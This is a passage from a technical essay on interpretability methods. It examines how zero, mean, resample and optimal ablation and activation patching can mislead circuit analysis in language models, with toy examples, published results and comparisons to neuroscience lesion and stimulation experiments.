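Mean ablation changes nothing here, because the mean of $a$ is 10. The researcher can also leave $a$ at zero and lower the threshold by 10. The output is then $\text{ReLU}(0 + c - 10 + 10) = \text{ReLU}(c)$, which is 0 or 4 as before. In Otchy and colleagues' model of HVC, neurons compensated in the same way, by lowering their firing thresholds after losing Nif's current.

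In neuroscientists' terms, $a$ is permissive. Zero ablation shows that the network needs $a$ but not why, whereas mean ablation removes only the information $a$ could carry about the input. Running both distinguishes the two roles in this example. The equivalent experiment in a finch would silence Nif and supply HVC with a steady current of the same average strength. If the song survived, Nif had only been keeping HVC excitable, but if syllables came out in the wrong order, the timing of Nif's bursts probably mattered too.

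Miller and colleagues describe a similar case in a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known in advance, because a compiler called Tracr had turned a short program into its weights. At each position, the transformer outputs the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One connection, from the input to an attention head in the second layer, matters only because it carries each token's position. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling replaces this signal with an identical one and does no damage, but zeroing the connection breaks the network.

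Arthur Conmy and colleagues had included that connection in what they took to be the correct circuit. When they tried to find this circuit with three search algorithms based on resampling, the algorithms seemed not to recover all of it correctly. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to search for connections, then compared the results of all three with the circuit that resampling implies. All three recovered that circuit perfectly.

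### When the mean is the wrong value

Mean ablation has its own blind spot. Suppose that $a$ is now either 0 or 20, equally often, and that later layers respond only to its distance from 10:

$$\text{ReLU}(\lvert a - 10 \rvert + c - 10).$$

On real inputs that distance is always 10, so the network works as before and $a$ is again irrelevant to the answer. But the mean of $a$ is 10, a value it never takes, so mean ablation makes the distance 0 and the signal from $c$ disappears. Zero ablation now does no harm, because 0 is one of the two values $a$ normally takes. Resampling does no harm in either example.

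Some real neurons have two peaks like this. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, plotted the activations of individual neurons in the attention layers of RoBERTa, a language model. Most neurons' activations were spread symmetrically around zero, so their mean was close to zero. A minority of neurons did not follow this pattern, and one had two peaks, neither at zero.

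The mean is the constant replacement that minimizes average squared error if the output is linear in the component's value $v$, so that $M(x; v) = m(x)v + b(x)$, and $m(x)$ is independent of the original value $a(x)$. This is because replacing $a(x)$ with $v$ causes an error of $m(x)(v - a(x))$. Both toy networks break the linearity condition because of the ReLU, and most real networks break it too. Li and Janson point out that the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice when the response is not linear.

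### The case for resampling

Causal scrubbing is a demanding test that uses resampling instead of zero or mean ablation. A researcher proposes what each part of a circuit does, then resamples every activation in ways that should make no difference if the proposal is right. Three objections to zero and mean ablation motivated the use of resampling.

A component may not normally output either zero or its mean, as in the toy networks, and later layers may respond to an unfamiliar value in an arbitrary direction. For example, a network that estimates quantities might give larger answers when an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation would then seem to do damage on inputs where the network already guesses too high, and to help where it guesses too low.

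The third objection concerns variation in a component's output. Training with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network as it learns, might produce a backup component that takes over whenever the main one outputs zero. Zeroing the main component would then activate the backup and preserve performance, so the main component would appear to do nothing. Resampling would instead replace the main component's output with misleading values, leaving the backup inactive. Performance would fall, which better reflects how much the network normally uses the main component.

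But a misleading value can increase the loss more than removing information would. Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, the sensible output would be 50% for each label, at a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the component instead carries the value for the other input, the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

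Something close to this happened when Miller and colleagues tested a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model left it right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. Resampling left it right 0% of the time, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. The proposed circuit scored 0% under resampling too. (Its discoverers had wanted to find where the model recalls the sport, not a complete circuit, so this doesn't refute them.)

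The disagreement about the backup component is therefore partly about what to measure. Researchers should want the backup to compensate when they are testing whether the network could manage without the main component, but not when they are testing whether the network normally relies on it.

### Separating lost information from harm

Li and Janson ask how well a model could have done without a component, and divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the input. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement value does, either by making the model treat $x$ as a different input or by conflicting with information from other components, which makes later activations incoherent.

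Their method for separating the two rests on a short proof. Let $g(v)$ be the average loss when the constant $v$ replaces the component's activation on every input. If the replacement is instead a random value $V$, chosen without regard to the input, then the loss is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[g(V)] \ \ge\ \min_v g(v) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

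The optimal constant removes all the component's information about the input, just as zero or resample ablation does. Any extra loss from those methods, $\Delta - \Delta_{\text{opt}}$, must therefore come from the replacement value.

They measured both quantities for each of the 156 attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

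| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, the inserted zero thus caused about 89% of the damage under zero ablation, and the inserted mean caused two thirds of the damage under mean ablation. The choice of method also changed the ranking of components. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, in which they replaced the names in each sentence with random ones and left the rest unchanged, so that the new activations would rarely conflict with the old. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and only 0.59 for zero ablation.

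Optimal and counterfactual ablation give nearly the same result for the median component, but the average loss is over eight times as high under counterfactual ablation. A few components must account for most of that gap, and for those few, changing the names raises the loss far more than removing the information does.

Li and Janson examined a different weakness of Gaussian noise in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Causal tracing is a technique for finding where a model recalls a fact. It adds noise to the tokens that name a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restores one group of components at a time and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%, which fell to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% when an optimal constant replaced the subject.

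Restoring any five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability with noise, but restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% with the constant. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. Noise had made a few important layers look less important and many unimportant ones look slightly useful.

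The main doubt about optimal ablation is that a constant tuned to the task might make later layers solve the task in a way the intact model doesn't. Li and Janson concede that this could happen with circuits but consider it unlikely on complex tasks, because unused duplicate mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. However, Pochinkov and colleagues note that redundant circuits are common even in transformers trained without dropout. A low loss under optimal ablation is good evidence that the model can perform the task without the component's information, but weaker evidence that it normally performs the task that way.

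"Spoofing" is also a slightly misleading name for some of the extra loss. When a researcher zeroes the constant $a$ in the threshold example, the optimal loss is 0, so all the damage counts as spoofing. But the damage comes from removing a constant that the output needed, not from imitating another input. Someone who reported only the optimal loss would miss that the network depends on $a$ at all.

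### Zero and the mean in image networks

Mean ablation can do more harm than zero ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ablated growing numbers of feature maps in networks trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. (A feature map is a grid showing how strongly one detector responds at each place in the image.) Replacing feature maps with their means did significantly more damage than replacing them with zeros, so the team used zeros in all its other experiments.

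The likely explanation is that these networks apply a ReLU in every layer except the last. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so later layers often receive zeros and can treat them as the absence of a feature. The unit's mean output is above zero, so replacing its output with that mean everywhere acts on later layers like a faint trace of the feature across the whole image. Morcos and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they warned that performance would probably collapse if the chosen value was one the unit rarely takes.

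The 2018 result has not held in newer image networks. In 2024, Pochinkov and colleagues overwrote random attention neurons in a vision transformer and several language models, at a point where no ReLU sets negative values to zero. They also tried replacing each neuron's value with its most common one, which they call its peak. The table shows how often two of the models gave the right answer with half of these neurons overwritten.

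| Replacement | Mistral 7B (next token) | Vision transformer (image class) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 51.3% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Activations from random inputs | 17.9–27.0% | 39.3% |

In the vision transformer, which neurons the team removed mattered far more than what replaced them, and the differences between peak, mean and zero ablation were not statistically significant.

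Resampling was usually the most harmful method, but the team took the replacement activations from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or, for the vision transformer, random pixels. Most of these are not inputs the models normally receive. The poor results are therefore not evidence against resampling from real inputs of the same kind, as causal scrubbing requires.

### Circuit scores and the replacement value

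Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the circuit still does the task. For indirect object identification (IOI), the score is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%.

Miller and colleagues retested the same circuit under slightly different conditions. The score was lower with resample ablation than with the mean ablation that Wang and colleagues had used. It also fell when Miller and colleagues ablated the outside components at every token position, rather than only at the positions that the circuit leaves out. It rose when they ablated individual connections between components instead of whole components. In the version that best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, with specific connections at specific positions, the median score was well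 above 100%, which would mean that the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does.

Smaller choices also affected the score. It increased with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, and Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per template. It was also higher when Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each sentence and averaged those, instead of averaging the logit differences first. Scores varied widely between sentences, with a few reaching tens of thousands of per cent, so a good average can hide sentences on which the circuit behaves very differently from the model.

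Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions. Its discoverers had tested whole components with resampling. Miller and colleagues argue that if the discoverers had tested connections instead, resampling would have made them trust the circuit less, and mean ablation might have made them trust it more. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed used exactly the same procedure, so the studies' scores are hard to compare.

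Li and Janson's results suggest that some of this sensitivity comes from spoofing. They searched automatically for small circuits in GPT-2 small. Among IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, the best one under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resampling. Optimal ablation is guaranteed some advantage over mean ablation and resampling because its constants are fitted to the circuit.

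The comparison with circuits people worked out by hand is more informative. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the search found IOI circuits that were no larger than the handmade one and had 84 to 85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the handmade one. On a second task, completing a year with a later one, the reductions were 70 to 84% under the first three methods and 42% under optimal ablation. If the handmade circuits contain the important components, as Li and Janson think, the older methods made them look much worse than they are.

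More recent evidence is reassuring about one kind of experiment. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. They ablated the circuit itself and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop after ablating a random set of components of the same size and type. Their main experiments used zero ablation, but they repeated the tests with mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value.

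Zero and mean ablation gave closely matching results. For circuits of attention heads and MLP layers, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits found by one standard search method, the extra accuracy loss from ablating the circuit rather than the random set averaged 56% of the model's normal accuracy with zero ablation and 59% with mean ablation. With another search method, the figures were 11% and 14%. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlations were lower, at 0.86 and 0.80, but Li and Subramani's conclusions held for these circuits too.

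This is consistent with Miller and colleagues' findings, because the experiments differ in ways that should make Li and Subramani's results more stable. Miller and colleagues replaced most of the network and tested whether the small remainder still worked, so the remainder received almost only replacement values. Li and Subramani replaced a small part and subtracted the damage caused by replacing a random set in the same way, which should cancel much of the harm that any zero or mean would do. Li and Subramani also didn't test resampling, which accounted for some of the largest differences in the earlier work. It is therefore reasonable to use zeros or means when comparing against a random control set, but a score for an isolated circuit is hard to interpret without the details of the ablation.

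### How close is this to diaschisis?

Zeroing a component whose steady output later layers depend on causes almost the same problem as diaschisis. In both cases, the damage occurs in a part the experimenter didn't touch, and more precise targeting would not prevent it. Losing a signal can cause this damage even if the signal carried no information.

Off-distribution states in general match diaschisis more loosely, because diaschisis is a loss of function and an off-distribution state is only an internal state that real inputs don't produce. Li and Janson point out that the activations in a network nearly determine one another, so changing one of them almost always creates a combination that is new to the network. Many such combinations are harmless because later layers respond to the new value just as they would to the old one. A replacement value can also do harm without creating an unfamiliar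 state, by making the network respond sensibly to the wrong input. Diaschisis has no real counterpart to this, since a destroyed area sends no signals. A closer comparison is with Otchy and colleagues' other rats, which lost their timing when light excited the motor cortex.

Brain areas are connected in loops, so a lesion can disturb areas that send input to the damaged tissue as well as areas that receive its output. Within one forward pass, however, an ablation can affect only later layers. Researchers can also compare every activation in those layers before and after the ablation, and can immediately try another replacement value to see whether the damage disappears.

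The ablated network also doesn't recover as HVC did. Its weights are frozen, so its thresholds don't change and it stays just as impaired however many times it is run. In this respect, ablation resembles muscimol more than a lesion.

Networks can adapt to missing parts only during training. A network trained with dropout learns to treat a zero as an absence of information, so zero ablation measures what a component contributed much more accurately. But Li and Janson advise against training models this way just to make them easier to study. The result would be a different model, and dropout tends to spread each computation over many components, which makes it harder to tell what any one of them does.

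## Does patching in real activations keep a network in states it normally reaches?

Resampling did no harm in either of the toy networks above because it only gives a component values that it takes on real inputs. But values that are ordinary individually can still be harmful in combination.

Suppose two components always agree. Both output +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. A later unit detects disagreement:

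$$\text{ReLU}(\lvert a - b \rvert - 1).$$

On real inputs the difference is 0, so the unit outputs 0. If a researcher resamples $a$, the components disagree about half the time. When they disagree, the difference is 2 and the unit outputs 1 for the first time. Training adjusts a unit's effect on the answer only on inputs where the unit fires, so this unit's effect is arbitrary.

Mean ablation would be safe here because the mean of $a$ is 0, which makes the difference 1, and the unit stays inactive. So none of the three standard methods (zero, mean and resample ablation) is safe in every network.

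### Mixing two real activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this problem is hard to avoid. Their simplest case is a component with two outputs whose natural values fill a disc of radius $r$. Take two points on the edge, one at $(r, 0)$ from the centre and the other at $(0, r)$. Copying the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives $(r, r)$, and its distance from the centre is

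$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2},$$

about 41% further out than any natural value.

Most patches stay inside the disc. If the natural values cover it evenly and the researcher picks both points at random, the patch lands outside with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} - 4/\pi^2$, or about 9%. But the proof extends to almost any shape. Patches are certain to stay inside a set of activations only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. Otherwise, a researcher could build a missing combination by patching one coordinate at a time. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

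Grant and colleagues then looked for such divergence in language models, using three common methods:

- Mean-difference patching subtracts the average activation in one condition from the average in another, and adds the result to an activation to switch its condition.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, and the team replaced activations with these approximate reconstructions.
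- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in activation space hold a variable of some proposed algorithm, then copies only those directions from one run into another.

They measured earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. Under all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. This shows that the methods produce off-distribution states, but not that researchers' conclusions from them are wrong. Some other interventions are much more extreme. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15.

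### Harmless and pernicious divergence

In the simplest case of harmless divergence, the next layer's weights cancel the change. Suppose that layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix of weights $W$, and a researcher has added a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh,$$

so the addition changes nothing. All the vectors with this property make up the null-space of $W$.

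Divergence can also be harmless outside the null-space. For example, a number $b$ might usually be 2 when another number is high and 1 when that number is low, while later layers use only the sign of $b$. Patching in $b = 1$ while the other number is high creates a new pair of values, but the output stays the same because $b$ is still positive.

Grant and colleagues stress that the harm from pushing a network outside its normal states depends on the claim a researcher is making. Adding a vector from a weight matrix's null-space to an activation doesn't change the result of multiplying by that matrix, but it does change the individual products that are summed to get the result, so it could mislead someone studying a single weight.

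They call a divergence pernicious if it changes the output through a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, an activation of four numbers feeds three units:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\ u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) \\ u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

The score is the sum of the three, and a score above zero means class A. Each class has two natural activations, which average [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] for A and [0, 0, 1, 0.5] for B. The mean-difference vector from B to A is therefore [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5]. Adding it to each B activation gives the two patched rows in the table.

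| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B: [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B: [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of both A's: [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

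Both patched activations score above zero, which can make it look as if the experiment has found what makes the network answer A. But the first gets its whole score from $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural activation. The second is harder to detect because its three unit outputs exactly match those of a natural A. Checking which ReLU units an intervention switches on, as Grant and colleagues suggest, would flag only the first.

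They also project the patched activations onto the line between the two natural A's. The score drops to 0, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the switch. However, both patched activations land on the midpoint of that line, and the midpoint itself scores 0 (last row of the table), meaning the network puts the average of its two A activations in class B. The projection has replaced one off-distribution state with another, so the drop is weak evidence about what caused the switch, and the firing of $u_3$ is much better evidence. The midpoint also shows that an average of natural activations can be an unsafe replacement even when all of them belong to the same class.

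A patch can also cause a dormant change, one that affects behaviour only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a class C with a score of $u_3 + k - 1$, where $k$ depends on the context. Given the first patched activation, the network outputs A when $k$ is below 0.75 and C when it is above. On natural activations, $k$ would have to exceed 1.25 for the network to output C (Grant and colleagues give a looser bound of 1). A researcher who tests the patch at $k = 0.5$ sees the expected switch to A and has no sign that the network will output C at 0.9. Ruling out dormant changes would require testing every context, which is not feasible.

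### Keeping interventions close to natural states

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to penalise divergence while DAS is learning its directions. For each patched activation $\hat{h}$, they take natural activations in which the variables already have the values that the patch is meant to produce. The average of these is the target, $h_{\text{CL}}$ (CL stands for counterfactual latent). They then add a second loss to the usual one:

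$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h} \cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert \hat{h} \rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{CL}} \rVert}.$$

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction.

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this loss a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy, which is the share of patches that produce the output the proposed algorithm predicts. The team also tested a modified loss on a small synthetic task with ten classes, where two features determine the class. Using only the modified loss, they cut the distance along those features from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%.

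They then trained on classes that lay close together and tested on widely spaced ones, and the reverse. The new loss did better than ordinary DAS on the unfamiliar classes. Over 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on unfamiliar classes. This is some evidence that divergence matters in practice, though the task was very simple.

The loss discourages all divergence, including harmless divergence, and Grant and colleagues warn that a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The loss also uses an average as its target. In their four-number example, the target for class A would be the midpoint that the network assigns to class B.

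*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) also criticises the loss for not specifically targeting pernicious divergence, and offers a way to test remedies. It adds pathways to a real model that have no effect when it runs on the benchmark's prompts. The model's natural computation stays the same, but researchers know which interventions are pernicious and can score detectors against that knowledge. The paper also cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates include interaction effects. These effects grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, which is another reason to patch between similar prompts.

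Another approach is to avoid straight lines between activations. If natural activations form a ring, for example, the average of two opposite points falls in the empty centre. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that fits a curved surface, or manifold, to the natural activations and moves along it, so that every intermediate state lies on the surface. This works only if the natural states form a continuous surface, however, and the two A activations above are isolated points with no natural states between them.

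### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers were already arguing about hidden pathways in 2023, because of patches that change only part of an activation. In subspace patching, a researcher chooses a direction $v$ of length 1 and copies across only the activation's position along it:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big((h' - h) \cdot v\big)\,v,$$

where $h$ is the activation in the current run and $h'$ is the one in the other run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a patch can have exactly the expected effect without touching the variable that the network uses.

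They illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first value is disconnected because it never affects the output. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0 on real inputs. The third carries $x$ to the output.

Suppose $x$ is 1 and the researcher patches from a run where $x$ is 5. Patching $h_3$ gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Patching along the direction midway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1$, which is also 5. Because the two runs differ in $h_1$, the second patch moves $h_2$ away from 0, while $h_3$, which normally carries the signal, keeps its old value.

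Both patched states are off-distribution, since $h_1$ and $h_3$ are always equal on real inputs. The first doesn't undermine the claim that $h_3$ carries the signal, because only the disconnected value is out of place. So showing that a patch takes the network off-distribution is not enough to discredit the patch.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to look for a direction that records which of the two names comes first, information that the Name Mover heads depend on. They searched the MLP in layer 8 (counting from 0), to which Wang and colleagues had attributed no significant role, and the residual stream just after that layer. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from its output.

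| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

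A fall of 100% would leave the model with no average preference between the names. Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference, although patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened it. Most of the effect disappeared when the team removed the disconnected part of the direction. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. (No part of the stream is disconnected from everything later, so there they removed the part that the Name Mover heads do not use to direct their attention.)

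The team found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished without the direction's disconnected part. They think this explains why a method for editing facts in a model's weights works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They argue that natural activations also vary along disconnected directions, so a good description of how a network represents something may well include a disconnected part.

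To show that the test can reject good directions, Wu and colleagues apply it to $h_3$ in the toy network. Removing the disconnected part of $h_3$ leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. Makelov and colleagues rescale it first, which brings the output to 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction, so we can't tell from the toy network whether the test is reliable.

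Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the logit difference can fall a long way without affecting behaviour. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point and argued that several components often share a signal, so three with an effect this large would together change the answer.

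In the factual-recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction need only make the model repeat the other run's answer, and would probably not work for any other fact. This is a serious weakness, but it does not apply to the IOI experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

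Wu and colleagues also repeated the IOI search and got nearly the same results, with about 70% of answers flipped for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. If so, their result supports the practical warning, because a patch in the MLP still removed almost half of the model's preference.

The MLP might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel, which would also explain why patching the whole layer had no effect. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely to be common, because they found an even stronger direction after randomizing the MLP's weights, and in a random layer any such pair would be an accident of linear algebra. A researcher who finds a direction should therefore also patch the whole component, and be suspicious if patching the direction has a large effect but patching the component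 has none.

### Detecting an off-distribution state

The *reward-lens* library tries to detect bad patches automatically. It collects a component's activations on ordinary inputs and computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. It then measures how far a patched activation $a$ is from the mean, relative to the usual variation in that direction:

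$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a - \mu)}.$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance. By default, the library flags any activation with $D$ above 2.

That threshold would be sensible in one dimension, because $D$ is then the number of standard deviations from the mean, but each further dimension adds its own variation. If activations follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution in $d$ dimensions, the average of $D^2$ is $d$, so a typical natural activation has a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$.

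| Dimensions | Typical distance | Natural activations with $D$ above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 13.5% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 94.7% |
| 4,096 | 64 | Practically all |

The models in the library's own experiments have activations of 4,096 numbers. A threshold that flagged 1% of natural activations would be about 65.6, and a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything. A threshold of 2 would make sense only if the researcher first compressed each activation to one or two numbers, or divided $D$ by $\sqrt{d}$. The researcher also needs at least 4,097 activations for the covariance matrix to have an inverse.

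The default threshold also undermines the next step, in which the library labels a flagged patch harmless if it changes the score by less than 10% of the original difference between the two answers, and pernicious if the change is larger. If every patch is flagged, "pernicious" just means "has a large effect", and researchers are looking for components with large effects. The rule would be doubtful even with a better threshold. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, patching $h_3$ is off-distribution and has a large effect, but it correctly identifies the value that carries the signal. And a patch with a small effect in one context may cause a dormant change in another. The library's paper reports no results from this check.

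Mahalanobis distance also can't detect when a mean activation is unusual, because the mean always has a distance of 0. The midpoint [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] would count as the most typical class-A activation possible, although it never occurs and the network puts it in class B.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses simpler checks in an experiment on Gemma 3, a language model from Google. It measures how much each altered activation differs from the original in direction and length, and compares that change with the differences between natural activations over 3,000 trials. The lengths stayed between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, stayed above 0.99. For 90% of natural pairs it lay between 0.997 and 1.000, so a value just above 0.99 would be unusual among natural pairs.

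These checks can miss a hidden pathway because they measure the activation as a whole. A researcher could raise a dormant direction from zero to nearly 8% of the activation's length, and the cosine similarity with the original would still be 0.997. A better argument in the same work is that the interventions moved activations about equally far at several token positions but had the relevant effect at only one. General disruption would probably have shown up at the other positions too. This doesn't rule out a hidden pathway at the position where the effect appeared.

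### Stimulating the brain on and off its manifold

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they stimulate neurons. They often describe a population's activity as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Because neurons' activities are correlated, these points stay close to a manifold with far fewer dimensions. Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, call a perturbation "within-manifold" if it shifts activity in a way consistent with the circuit's natural patterns, and "outside-manifold" if it produces activity that the circuit would not naturally show.

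Electrical and optogenetic stimulation are generally outside-manifold unless the experimenter designs them around the circuit's natural activity patterns. Staying on the manifold usually requires exciting some individual neurons and inhibiting others with millisecond precision. Shenoy and Kao add that outside-manifold stimulation may still reveal how the circuit behaves in states that nobody has explored.

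Activation patching has a clear advantage here because patching the entire residual stream at one token position inserts a complete pattern that the network itself produced. But that pattern may not fit the activations at the other positions, which still come from a different input.

Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*, raise a similar concern about brains, where activity follows particular paths along the manifold. They comment on an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues used light to make single neurons fire in the cortex of living animals. A decoder given only the surrounding activity could identify the neuron much more easily when light had triggered the spike than when the spike was spontaneous, so the network evidently responded differently to the two kinds of spike. Farrell and Toyoizumi propose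 calling a perturbation "off-dynamics" if it takes activity away from its typical paths.

Brains can also return towards natural patterns after a crude stimulus. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) trained mice to avoid a part of an arena where they received shocks. They genetically tagged hippocampal neurons that were active during the task, so that light would later excite them. Two weeks later they put the mice in a similar arena where the mice had never been shocked, and flashed the light 4 or 10 times a second. The seven mice with tagged memory neurons avoided the place where the shock would have been. Six mice with neurons tagged in the safe arena did not, nor did four whose tagged neurons could not respond to light.

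The stimulus was artificial, since no natural memory consists of neurons firing in time with a light. But when Jou and colleagues recorded from awake mice, the light did not impose its rhythm on the whole network. Neurons that normally fire in particular places kept doing so, and pairs of neurons that tended to fire together before the stimulation still tended to during it (a correlation of 0.48). While mice ran along a track, 22% of tagged and 19% of untagged neurons increased their firing, a difference that was not significant. The researchers conclude that the light led the network to produce its own stored patterns.

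The match with natural activity was only approximate. Activity was less stable during stimulation than before it, and tests that find no significant difference are weak evidence that two things are the same. The recordings also came from mice running on a track or with their heads held still, so they don't show what the hippocampus did while stimulated mice avoided the shock zone.

Jou and colleagues attribute the network's stability to feedback, especially inhibition that rises and falls with excitation. Under anaesthesia, which may upset this balance, 45% of the recorded cells fired more in time with the light, although only about 15% were tagged. A transformer is more like the anaesthetised mouse in this respect, because its later layers can add to the residual stream but cannot go back and bring the patched activation closer to a natural state.

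## If behaviour survives the loss of a part, was the part unused?

After a component of a transformer is ablated, later layers sometimes change what they add to the residual stream and make up for most of the loss, so the output stays nearly the same. A researcher who judges the component by the drop in performance will then conclude that it hardly mattered, even if the intact model relied on it heavily. Neuroscientists run the same risk when an animal performs well after a lesion.

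Compensation can happen in at least four ways:

- Redundancy: another part could already do the same job.
- Release: the lost part also kept an opposing influence going, and that influence fades once the part is gone.
- Homeostatic adjustment: over hours or days, surviving neurons change their excitability until the circuit works again.
- Relearning: the system finds a new way to do the task through practice or training.

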